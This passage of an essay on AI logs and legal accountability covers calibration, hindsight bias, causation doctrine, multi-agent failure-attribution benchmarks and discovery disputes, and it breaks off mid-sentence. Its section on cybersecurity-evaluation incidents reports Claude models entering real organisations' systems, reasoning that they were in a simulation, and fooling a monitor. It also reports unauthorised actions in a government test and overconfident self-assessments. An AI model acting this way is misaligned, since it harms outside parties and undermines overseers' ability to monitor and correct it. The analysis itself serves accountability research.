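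Models are much more overconfident about long tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 programming tasks, then asked the same model to review each solution and estimate the probability that it was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73%, but only 35% of its solutions worked. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 agents were overconfident on all five benchmarks in the study.

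The number also depends on the wording of the prompt. In one of Kaddour and colleagues' examples, a reviewing agent gave a faulty solution an 85% chance of being correct. When prompted to look for problems, the agent gave the same solution a 25% chance. An investigator who finds "85%" in a log therefore needs the prompt that produced it to interpret the number.

Developers can correct overconfidence by rescaling the estimates against past results. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this reduced the average calibration error to 1 percentage point. But the rescaled estimates would still barely distinguish working solutions from faulty ones, because rescaling does not change their order. A system that gave every task a 35% chance would be perfectly calibrated if 35% of tasks succeeded, but its estimates would not show which tasks were more likely to succeed. Better information may exist inside the model. *Closing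 the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated internal signal of accuracy that was almost unrelated to the confidence the model stated. Logs that hold only the model's text would omit this signal.

### Why one case cannot show an error

Suppose now that the sepsis tool is calibrated, including for patients after surgery. Of every 100 patients it scores at 20%, about 20 will develop sepsis, and none of the 100 will trigger an alert. The patient who died may have been one of the 20.

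His sepsis is weak evidence that the score was wrong. Sepsis would be twice as likely if the true risk for patients like him were 40% rather than 20%, so his case doubles the odds in favour of 40% over 20%. That is not enough to conclude that the score was wrong unless there were already good reasons to suspect the tool.

Many cases together can show whether a logged probability was wrong. If 100 patients logged at 20% really have that risk, the number who become septic will usually be between 12 and 28, so 40 would be strong evidence of an error. Ten such patients would provide much weaker evidence, because four or more would become septic by chance about one time in eight. A single hospital may have few surgical patients with similar readings, while a vendor could pool many hospitals' records. Epic told Wong and colleagues that 731 hospitals were using the second version of its model in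 August 2025. Evidence of an error is therefore more likely to be in the vendor's pooled data than in one patient's log.

The log contains up to 96 scores a day for each patient, but these are not independent tests, because they describe the same person. Tuttle and colleagues criticise evaluations that use a septic patient's highest score in the hours before onset, since nobody knows in advance which hours those will be. An investigator who looks up the highest score after a death is also choosing it in hindsight, and may overestimate how alarming the record looked at the time.

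### The value judgement in the threshold

Even if a risk of 20% is accurate, whether the tool should have sent an alert also depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. Let *p* be the probability of sepsis, *M* the harm from a missed case and *F* the harm from a false alarm.

1. Without an alert, the expected cost is *pM*.
2. With an alert, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*.
3. An alert is the better choice when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently when *p*/(1 − *p*) > *F*/*M*.

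At a threshold of 25%, *p*/(1 − *p*) is 0.25/0.75, or one third, so the hospital is treating a miss as three times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio would be four at a threshold of 20% and nearly six at 15%. To justify an alert for this patient, the committee would have had to consider a miss at least four times as bad as a false alarm.

A ratio of three can be reasonable even though a miss can end in death and a false alarm takes a nurse a few minutes. *M* is only the additional harm from not sending an alert, and nurses often notice sepsis without one. *F* includes the effect on later alerts, because staff who get many false alarms may start to ignore them. Tuttle and colleagues' hour-by-hour analysis found 24 false alerts for every true one. After weighing these effects, one committee could defend 25% and another 15%.

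The ratio of three also holds only if the score is a calibrated probability. At the Boston hospitals, a raw threshold of 25 flagged about six stays without sepsis for every stay with it. A hospital that knowingly accepted that many false alarms would be treating a miss as at least six times as bad as a false alarm, although its log would show the same threshold of 25.

People made this judgement, or should have made it, but the patient's log entry does not record it. The entry would be the same whether the committee debated the costs for a month or accepted the vendor's suggestion without discussion. American lawyers often describe negligence with a formula from Judge Learned Hand, under which a precaution is required if its burden is less than the probability of an injury multiplied by the injury's severity. The log provides at best the probability, so the burden and the severity have to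 come from other evidence.

The score may be even less useful for judging the nurse's decision. The tool sends an alert only at 25% or above, so the nurse may never have seen the 20% score. If so, a fair judgement of the nurse has to start from the absence of an alert and whatever the hospital had told staff about the tool's misses.

### Reading the number after the harm

Investigators usually open the log because something has gone wrong, and knowing the outcome can distort their judgement. Hindsight bias makes the outcome seem more predictable than it was. Outcome bias makes the decision seem worse because it turned out badly, even when investigators know exactly how large the risk was.

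Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, isolated the second effect by giving students the probabilities. In one experiment, 20 students rated a physician's decision to perform heart surgery with an 8% risk of death, on a scale from −3 to 3. The average rating was 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died. Seven of the eight students who were asked said that outcomes should not affect such ratings, but their ratings still showed the bias.

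Another of their cases resembles the sepsis alert. A woman has a 5% chance of a curable cancer, and she and her physician agree not to treat it immediately unless the probability is at least 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but also give a positive result for 20% of healthy people. Even a positive result would raise the probability only to about 17%, so the X-ray could not change the treatment and the physician was right to skip it. Despite the agreed threshold and known probability, 41 students rated the decision lower when the woman turned out to have cancer (an average of −9.3 on a scale from −30 to 30) than when she turned out to be healthy (−1.0). In a later experiment with 29 students, the difference almost disappeared for this case, but the bias remained across the cases as a whole.

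*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart surgery case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. Participants had to state the 8% risk correctly before rating the physician's decision. They still rated it 1.81 on average when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed. This is strong evidence that showing reviewers the probability does not remove outcome bias.

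The evidence on hindsight bias is more mixed. In the original experiments, reported in *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, Fischhoff (1975) told people how a historical episode had ended and asked what probability they would have given that ending without knowing it. They gave higher figures than people who did not know the ending. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) reproduced the effect with 890 participants. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference in its main comparison among 431 Brazilians, and a 2024 replication attempt by Pinto also failed.

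In ten experiments with 2,043 people, Kneer and Skoczeń (2023), in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, found that a harmful outcome raised people's estimates of the probability of harm, and with them their judgements of negligence and culpability. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises an experiment in which professional judges who knew about the harm also considered it more foreseeable and found negligence more often. The legal scholar Richard Lempert, in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, disputes the argument that such biases make juries unfit to set punitive damages, which courts award to punish rather than to compensate.

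Roese and Vohs (2012) divide hindsight bias into distorted memory, beliefs about how likely the event was, and beliefs about one's own ability to predict it. A recorded probability should correct the first, because reviewers can look up the score instead of relying on memory. Baron and Hershey accept that when a reviewer does not know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some evidence that the risk looked high. A log that shows what the decision-maker saw makes this inference unnecessary. But a reviewer may still think that the score was obviously too low, or that a competent nurse would have known better.

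The logged 20% may also make matters worse, because after the death it can look like a warning that the hospital ignored, although beforehand it was one of many scores below the threshold. In Viscusi's *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), almost 500 people eligible for jury service considered product safety cases and awarded punitive damages more often when the company had systematically weighed risks against costs. A hospital might likewise be punished for recording why it treats a miss as only three times as bad as a false alarm, even though that record would give a later forum the evidence it needs.

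Attempts to find effective remedies for hindsight bias had been "largely unsuccessful", according to a 2002 study of audit litigation quoted in Conklin's *Mitigating Hindsight Bias* (2022). But *The mitigation of hindsight bias in judges' evaluation of auditor decisions*, which tested two methods on 157 American state judges, found that one made their verdicts on auditors significantly more favourable. Logs also make a simple precaution possible. A hospital could mix the entries for the patient who died with those of similar patients who recovered, and ask reviewers to judge all the decisions before they learn the outcomes.

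### From a probability to a legal cause

Even if the committee set the threshold carelessly, the family has to show that the patient would more likely than not have lived otherwise. The log records a probability of sepsis, but the court needs the risk of death with prompt treatment and with delayed treatment, which has to come from studies of other patients.

Suppose that delay raises the risk of death for patients this ill from 60% to 75%. Of 100 patients who get late treatment, 75 die. If delay never saves anyone, 60 of them would have died anyway and 15 died because of the delay. The chance that delay caused any one of these deaths is therefore 15/75, or 20%, so the family loses on these figures alone. The 20% matches the logged score only by coincidence.

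If delay raises the risk of death from *p*₀ to *p*₁, the chance that it caused a given death is (*p*₁ − *p*₀)/*p*₁. This exceeds one half only when delay more than doubles the risk, which is impossible if the patient's risk was already 60%. The families of the sickest patients therefore cannot win on statistics alone, however careless the delay. Evidence about the individual patient can change the figure, and the log may help by showing how long the delay lasted.

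The assumption that delay never saves anyone also matters. Without it, delay could have caused up to 40 of the 75 deaths, since 40 in 100 patients survive with prompt treatment. The chance that delay caused a given death could then be as high as 53%, which would pass the test. But delay would also have to save 25 patients who would have died with prompt treatment, which is hard to believe of sepsis.

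The calculation also depends on what would have happened otherwise, which the log does not record. Mello asks whether, in areas where clinicians do better with AI, the patient would have escaped injury without it. A 15% threshold would have triggered an alert, but under the hospital's older once-a-shift screening, a nurse might not have noticed the sepsis any sooner.

Some courts address the problem of proof with the loss-of-chance doctrine, which treats the reduced chance of survival as the injury. Prompt treatment would have given the patient a 40% chance of survival and delay left him with 25%, so he lost 15 percentage points. The family then has to prove only that delay probably reduced his chance, and typically receives a corresponding share of the full damages. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), the Washington Supreme Court allowed a claim over a late cancer diagnosis that had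 reduced a patient's chance of survival from 39% to 25%. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected a similar claim in which the patient's chance had fallen from 42% to 25%.

The case for the doctrine is clearest when many patients are considered together. Under the ordinary rule, a hospital whose delays killed 15 in every 100 such patients would pay nothing. If it paid each of the 75 bereaved families 15% of full damages, the total would equal full damages for about 11 deaths. If it instead paid each family 20%, the chance that delay caused a given death, the total would equal full damages for exactly 15.

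The main objection is that most of the money goes to families whose relatives would have died anyway. Loss of chance can also make defendants pay too much overall if courts apply it only to weak claims. If delay raises the risk of death from 10% to 40%, the chance that it caused a given death is 75%. Under the ordinary rule, the hospital pays in full for all 40 deaths per 100 delayed patients, although it caused only 30. Even with loss of chance, the family would still have to show that someone breached a duty, and the committee's reasons for choosing 25% are better evidence on that question than the patient's score of 20%.

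## Tracing a harmful outcome through the log to its cause

The third premise is that an investigator can tell from the log whose act or omission caused the harm. A court that asks whether delay killed the patient must also ask what caused the delay. An investigator has few places to look when one tool produces one score. The search is harder when several AI agents share a task, because an early mistake can pass through many reasonable-looking steps before anything visibly goes wrong.

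Failure attribution means using a log to identify which component and which step caused a failure. Researchers test it on logs of failures with known causes, and usually have a language model analyze the logs.

### How often investigators find the right step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard benchmark, Who&When, which is built from 184 failures of 127 multi-agent systems. The systems were trying to answer practical questions, often by searching the web. For each log, three experts named the responsible agent and the decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed. The experts spent 84 hours labeling and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels.

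Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to language models in three ways: all at once, one step at a time, or by repeatedly asking which half contained the mistake. At best, the models identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in 14.2%.

AI investigators have since improved considerably. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026), one model turned each log into a map of what every agent received and produced, with links wherever a later step inherited an earlier error. A second model started from a suspect step and followed the links backwards, checking each one against the original log. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simply prompted current models to find the mistake. Both studies report separate results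 for systems assembled by an algorithm and for a more complex, human-designed system with much longer logs.

| Study and type of system | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, both types | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues, algorithm-assembled | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues, human-designed | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Zheng and colleagues, algorithm-assembled, best model | 66.7% | 52.4% |
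| Zheng and colleagues, human-designed, best model | 82.1% | 39.3% |

Across both types, the method of Bakish and colleagues found the decisive step in 86 of 183 logs, or 47%, about three times the 2025 rate. It was not given the correct answer to the original question, which the models had in half of the 2025 runs. Much of the progress comes from stronger models. Claude Opus 5 found 46.4% of the decisive steps in the algorithm-assembled systems when it read only the raw log, and the map added about nine percentage points. The 39.3% figure is less certain because it appears to represent 11 correct answers out of only 28 logs.

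For the human-designed system, which is closer to what a company would deploy, the step the investigator names is still more likely to be wrong than right, so the finding would not meet the civil standard of proof without other evidence. It could still save an investigator time, because Bakish and colleagues' method came within three steps of the labelled error in 84% of the algorithm-assembled cases.

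### What a fuller log adds

Who&When's logs contain what each agent produced but leave out much of what it received. If an agent searched for the wrong year, an investigator cannot tell whether it misread its instructions or followed bad ones. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the missing inputs make at least 21% of the Who&When failures impossible to attribute reliably.

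The TraceElephant benchmark measures how much a fuller record helps an investigator trace a failure to its cause. It has 220 failures from three agent systems, with complete inputs and outputs, the configuration of each system, and a working copy that investigators can rerun. With outputs alone, an AI investigator named the right agent in 54% of cases and the right step in 17%. With the full record, it reached 66% and 30%. When it could also rerun the system from a suspected step and check whether a change fixed the result, it reached 67% and 33%. In these tests, the investigator knew the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, it named the right step in 28% of cases, even with the full record and reruns.

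*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) examines which parts of a log help trace a failure to its cause. It uses 312 generated runs of simple workflows that update a record, 216 of them with a planted fault. In each faulty run, one of nine components selects a valid reference to the wrong record. Later components correctly act on that reference, so the system updates the wrong record and a final check fails, possibly many steps after the original mistake.

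With the full log, five leading models found the step where the fault began in 34% to 97% of cases. Zhu and Pu then reduced the same logs to the generic fields of two common monitoring standards, OpenTelemetry and OpenInference. The models still detected almost every failure, but found its origin in at most 0.5% of cases. Removing only the content of the components' choices was enough to stop all five models from finding the origin in any case. A company can record more than the generic fields, and the test used artificial workflows with one type of fault. But a monitoring system that reliably reports failures may hold almost no evidence of what caused them.

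When a log fits more than one cause, an investigator should decline to name one. Zhu and Pu tested whether five AI models would do this, using pairs of runs that had different origins but looked identical in the log. Prompting the models to answer only if the evidence supported one origin reduced unsupported answers from three of them by between 12.5 and 48.6 percentage points, but the other two named a single origin every time. A confident answer from an AI investigator is therefore weak evidence that the log contains enough to identify the cause.

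### Failures with no agreed culprit

Some low scores reflect disputable labels rather than poor investigation. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, re-examined 29 of the Who&When failures and considered the expert label uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the system had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. In five, the fault lay between two agents. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the step that the experts had named. (Some cases had more than one problem.)

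In one of the failures, a coordinating agent told a browsing agent to click on a control that did not exist. The browsing agent did not report that the control was missing and clicked on something unrelated. The log records both actions clearly, so the disagreement about which agent to name as the cause is not about what happened.

GPT-5 also agreed with the experts' labels less often in uncertain cases (7%) than in clear ones (53%). Ma and colleagues therefore stopped scoring investigators against labels. Instead, they propose a cause, edit the suspect instruction or plan, and rerun the system from that point. If the task now succeeds, the proposed cause has some support. This repaired between 18% and 28% of the failures in their main tests, and several different edits could each repair the same failure. A court cannot assign blame by picking the easiest repair, as an engineer might, because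 the easiest place to prevent a mistake may not be where anyone did wrong.

Researchers can avoid disputes about labels by causing the failures themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes a successor benchmark, Who&When Pro, with 12,326 failed runs. Its developers took successful runs, planted one error in each, and kept those that then failed, so the planted error was certainly a cause. However, *DeFA* (2026), which tested investigators on 300 of these runs, notes that some have several acceptable answers.

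The benchmarks also define the decisive error differently. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, assigned to check facts, misses it. Under the Who&When definition, the decisive error is the invention, because it came first and correcting it would have led to success. In TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues instead choose the point at which failure became inevitable, and attribute the failure to the checker. In the sepsis death, the Who&When rule would select the tool that scored the patient too low, while the TraceElephant rule would select the nurse, if noticing what the tool missed was part of the nurse's job. The log supports both answers, and choosing between them requires a view about who was supposed to do what.

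### Two sufficient causes, a blocked cause and an omission

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, argue that naming one culprit is often the wrong task. They designed a system for investigating accidents in factories and warehouses where AI agents direct robots, and their simulated accidents include three situations that a single name misrepresents:

- Two controllers each order a robot arm to move while a worker is within reach, and either order would have been enough. Cancelling one would not have prevented the injury, so a simple test of whether the harm would have happened anyway clears both.
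- A second controller sends the same order, but a safety lock stops it from reaching the arm. The two orders look identical in a log of messages, although only one of them did anything.
- A supervising agent should have ordered a halt and did not. The log has no entry for an order that nobody sent.

Who&When handles the first situation by assuming that everything after the corrected mistake also goes right. Its definition therefore picks out the earlier order, even if the two controllers were equally careless.

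*Audita* gives each participant a grade between 0 and 1, using a formula that the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern developed. Let *X* be a smallest set of actions that would have to change to prevent the harm. Let *W* be any other facts that must stay as they were for that change to work. Each action in *X* then gets a grade of 1/(|*X*| + |*W*|), where the bars mean the number of items in the set. If a participant belongs to several such sets, the highest grade counts. For two sufficient orders, the calculation is:

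1. If the first controller had not sent its order, the second order would still have moved the arm. The same is true the other way round.
2. If neither had sent an order, the worker would have been safe. *X* therefore contains both orders, and *W* is empty.
3. Each controller gets 1/(2 + 0) = 1/2.

These grades happen to add up to one, but other cases give different totals, so an insurer cannot use the grades as shares of the bill. If the arm moves only when it receives both orders, cancelling either would have prevented the injury, so each controller gets a grade of 1 and the total is 2. The same formula applies to votes. If all three members of a committee vote for a threshold of 25%, two of them would have to switch to defeat it, so each member gets 1/2. If the vote is two to one, either supporter could have changed the result, so both get 1.

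Thompson rejects the excuse that someone else would have done the same thing. The formula also rules it out as a full excuse, because a second sufficient cause lowers the first participant's degree of responsibility but never to zero.

To handle blocked orders, *Audita* first checks whether an action's effect reached the outcome, and gives a grade of zero if it did not. It treats an omission as a possible cause only if someone has registered a duty to act. Without that limit, anyone's failure to stop the robot would count as a possible cause, even if they did not know the robot existed.

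In the sepsis case, the grades do little to distinguish the parties. Either a higher score from the vendor's model or a lower threshold set by the committee would have triggered the alert, so the vendor and the committee each get a grade of 1 for its absence. If closer observation would have revealed the sepsis as early as the alert would have, the nurse also gets a 1 for the delay. Distinguishing them further depends on what each was obliged to do.

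### Duty, breach, causation and harm

Du and Chen therefore report four findings for each participant, matching the elements of negligence: duty, breach, causation (the grade) and harm (the outcome with its severity). A nurse who skipped a required check an hour before the patient showed any sign of sepsis would have breached a duty without causing any harm. A nurse who did everything the hospital required might still have contributed to the delay without breaching any duty. A format that allows only one name cannot record either finding.

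People have to set the duties. When Du and Chen changed the standard of conduct but kept the causal facts of their incidents the same, the finding on culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. In the hospital, one standard might require the nurse to examine surgical patients regularly regardless of what the tool reports, while another might allow the nurse to rely on the alerts. The nurse could be culpable under the first standard but not the second, even though the log is the same.

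Separating the four findings also makes it possible to report that nobody was at fault. In 300 simulated accidents without a culprit, *Audita* never blamed anyone. Language models that read the same records named a culprit in every run, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. In another test, AI agents with separate roles worked together on school mathematics problems. *Audita*'s grades differed from the correct ones by an average of 0.159, compared with 0.589 for a language model's.

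These results are weaker evidence than they appear. Du and Chen defined the correct grades with the same theory of responsibility that *Audita* uses, so the comparison favours their system over investigators who were asked for a single name. All the incidents were simulated, although the researchers modelled the physical ones on 42 public reports of robot accidents. *Audita*'s advantage also disappeared when the investigator had only a log. On Who&When, whose logs nobody can rerun, a reduced version of *Audita* identified the right agent in 41% of cases and the right step in 32%, while an ordinary language model achieved between 41% and 51% for agents and between 26% and 34% for steps.

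The guarantees also depend on three assumptions. The first is that investigators can rerun every component exactly. With hosted models, they can only estimate how often a change would have prevented the harm, and they cannot replay events on a hospital ward at all.

Tracing an outcome to its cause also requires all influence between participants to pass through the log. When Du and Chen deliberately moved 31% of the coordination outside the log, some responsibility became invisible, although the system did not shift it onto anyone else. The assumption fails in a hospital, where a manager may tell nurses in a corridor to trust the alerts. The log would then show only that a nurse did nothing, without the manager's instruction.

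The third assumption is that nobody has stolen the keys participants use to sign their messages. Even then, a participant with a valid key can behave maliciously. In 600 simulated incidents, an attacker arranged events so that an innocent participant's ordinary message triggered the harm. *Audita* gave the innocent participant the maximum causal grade every time but never found it culpable, because it had breached no duty. Assigning blame by causation alone would have incriminated the wrong party, even though every log entry was true.

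Du and Chen prove that, even under ideal conditions, a standard based only on the record will either condemn some participants who followed the rules or miss some harmful errors, because a participant can follow every rule and still make an honest mistake that causes harm. Du and Chen intend the findings as evidence for insurers, regulators and courts, who would still have to decide on liability.

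### Models that entered real systems during tests

The most detailed public investigation of this kind is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), which concerns Claude models that attacked real organisations during safety tests. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access, and the models entered the systems of real organisations.

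The logs were essential for discovering the incidents. Anthropic found them by searching 141,006 test runs, and the two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that this search missed a fourth incident because it overlooked a set of transcripts. A second search, of about 481 million transcripts, found no others of similar severity.

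Investigators could establish from the transcripts which actions each model took and in what order. They found that each model had worked alone, kept to its assigned task and not tried to hide its actions. The transcripts also showed that the prompts had not specified which systems were off limits, and that the model in the fourth incident had repeatedly tried to abandon the task.

It was harder to establish why the models continued. In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew this judgment and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs from their own statements. It now found biased reasoning and recklessness, partly from a closer reading of the transcripts and partly from new experiments.

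Investigators showed separate copies of Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, each piece of evidence from the run without the surrounding context. The copies judged that 79% of the evidence probably came from real systems, but the original model had clearly made that judgment in only about 1% of its steps. The investigators also reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to a harmful plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. It acknowledged that the internet might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but went ahead about as often as before. Telling it plainly that the system was real did stop it from carrying out the original plan. The model's stated belief that it was in a simulation therefore explains less of its conduct than it appeared to from the transcript.

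For Claude Opus 4.7, the reruns supported a different explanation. The model had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Further evidence that the company was real made little difference. Adding a notice that access was not permitted cut the share of reruns in which the model interacted with the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining interactions involved only reading. An explicit instruction from the operator reduced the share to zero.

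A third model had stopped on its own after recognising a real company. In July, Anthropic had treated this as an encouraging sign. When investigators reran the model from that moment, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. The log accurately recorded that the model had stopped, but a reader who took this as typical would have been badly misled.

Automated readers also had trouble with the models' written reasoning. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about half of Mythos 5's actions when it could not read the reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because the talk of a simulation led it to classify the actions as harmless. For the model that stopped, the monitor needed the reasoning and flagged nothing when it saw only the actions and their results, so hiding the reasoning from investigators is not a general solution.

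Other causes could not have appeared in the transcripts or any other record of the test. Anthropic had trained a version of Mythos 5 with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, then released a version trained without them, partly because staff found that version more usable. The company now considers leaving them out a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour, although it found no single root cause.

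An investigator could infer from a transcript that the model had reached the internet despite the prompt, but not who had left the connection open or who should have checked it. Anthropic attributed the misconfiguration to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environments. Anthropic said that both companies could have checked the connections beforehand, monitored the runs as they happened, or reviewed the logs more thoroughly. It did not say which company had agreed to do what, so an outsider cannot tell which one was responsible for each precaution.

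The incidents would not have happened if the connection had been closed, or if the models had stopped at the first good evidence that their targets were real. Both the misconfiguration and the models' conduct were therefore necessary, and each gets a grade of 1 under the formula from *Audita*, so it would be a mistake to treat only one as the cause. A separate incident supports treating the models' conduct as a problem in its own right. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which had deliberately given it internet access.

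Anthropic was investigating its own models and supplier, and only it had the complete records. It has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, with access to further transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. METR is more likely to learn who was supposed to check the connection from the employees than from the transcripts.

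## Who can obtain the log and how far courts trust it

The fourth premise is that the people who are owed an explanation can obtain the log and rely on it. Anthropic chose to give METR access to its transcripts, but a bereaved family cannot count on a company to share its log voluntarily. The company that may be at fault usually holds the log, and often has the only copy. If it refuses to hand it over, the family has to go to court.

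### Court-ordered disclosure and the penalty for lost evidence

In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents and data from the other before trial. This is called discovery, and English courts have a similar procedure called disclosure. If a party refuses, the judge can order it to comply. If it disobeys the order, the judge can impose penalties under Rule 37(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, such as treating a disputed fact as proven, stopping the party from raising a defence, or holding it in contempt. The most severe penalty for a defendant is a default judgment, which means losing the case without a trial.

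Rule 37(e) covers lost electronic data. A party must preserve data once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If a company then loses data because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them, and nobody can restore or replace them, the judge may order measures to make up for the damage to the other side's case. The judge must find that the company intended to deprive the other side of the data before telling jurors to presume that the data were unfavourable to the company or deciding the case against it.

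A company that deletes its logs every 30 days, before it has any reason to expect a lawsuit, does not break this rule. Laws that require companies to keep logs for a minimum period, as the EU's AI Act eventually will, would help here. Injured parties also have difficulty proving intent, because the evidence of who deleted what is usually on the company's own computers.

### The crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

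A lawsuit against Tesla shows how much can depend on a single file. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S went through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles per hour. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the car killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. They had been standing beside a parked SUV. The driver, George McGee, was using Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system and had bent down to look for his phone. Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla, claiming that Autopilot was defective.

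After a crash, a Tesla compiles video and sensor data into a file the company calls a snapshot and sends it to Tesla's servers. Engineers can use the snapshot to make a video of what the car detected and how it responded. Electrek (2025) reported that McGee's car uploaded its snapshot within about three minutes of the crash and then deleted its own copy.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) recounts how the plaintiffs obtained the snapshot. They asked for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla found camera footage and some diagnostic logs, but no snapshot. It searched its index for the identifiers of the car's computer and the trip, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. After two hearings in 2024, Tesla still maintained that it had produced everything it had.

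The plaintiffs then obtained the car's computers, which the Florida Highway Patrol had kept. Both sides inspected them in October 2024. Tesla recovered some additional logs but did not produce the snapshot, which had been on its servers for five and a half years. The plaintiffs' experts recovered the full snapshot from the same computers. FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling* quotes The Washington Post's account of how a hacker known for recovering data from damaged Teslas searched a copy of the computer's contents. Within minutes he found key data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash.

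The plaintiffs accused Tesla of deliberately hiding the file and trying to destroy evidence. They asked Judge Beth Bloom for a default judgment, or at least a ruling that Autopilot was defective. She refused both in April 2025. She did not find enough evidence that Tesla had intended to withhold the data, although it could have searched more carefully. The plaintiffs also had everything they needed three months before the trial. She called the failure negligent and ordered Tesla to pay the resulting costs, including lawyers' and experts' fees. The Spokesman-Review quotes Tesla's side as saying, "We didn't think we had it, and we found out we did."

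In August 2025, a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports compensation of $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, as did a coalition that included the US Chamber of Commerce. The Chamber's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

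The crash data could help the jury determine what the car had detected. The plaintiffs said, for example, that the logs would prove its radar had picked up the parked SUV from more than 350 feet away. But no data could have produced the 33% figure, which depends on what a carmaker and an inattentive driver each owed to people at the roadside.

The case only partly supports the fourth premise. The plaintiffs obtained the log and won, but only because the police had kept the car's computers and the plaintiffs could pay experts to examine them. Those computers provided a second record, independent of Tesla's servers, that exposed the company's mistake. A lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) advised people who blame a car's automated features to have the insurer keep the wreck until they know the cause. When an AI system runs entirely on the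 vendor's servers, the injured party has no comparable hardware to preserve. If the vendor searches badly and reports that it has no log, the injured party may have no way to discover the error.

In a different Florida case, a state judge did find deliberate obstruction, ruling that Tesla acted "willfully or with contumacious and deliberate disregard" of two discovery orders from 2023, according to the order quoted by CleanTechnica (2025). Tesla eventually produced 123,000 pages of test reports and related material in July 2025, days before the hearing on penalties. In what appears to be the same case, a family whose 19-year-old daughter died in a crash later asked the court to end the case in its favour, according to Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*. The family wanted records of tests on the underside of the car, which no log of the crash itself would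 have contained.

### Chat histories in suits against OpenAI

In lawsuits over ChatGPT, the log is the chat history, and both sides tend to rely on it. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, allege that ChatGPT coached him. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that his full chat history showed it had not caused his death. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025) reports on another suit, over a man who killed his mother and then himself, in which the mother's estate alleges that OpenAI will not provide the full chat logs. If that is true, OpenAI can study the complete history in such a case while the other side has only parts of it.

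The largest dispute of this kind concerns a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. An 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 after she repeatedly described gun violence. Its staff considered alerting the police but decided not to, and she opened another account. Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI in California. The province's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the chat history with the government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

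OpenAI also asked the court to seal the conversations quoted in the lawsuits. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected most of this request on 3 December 2026. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) sets out her response to each of OpenAI's arguments:

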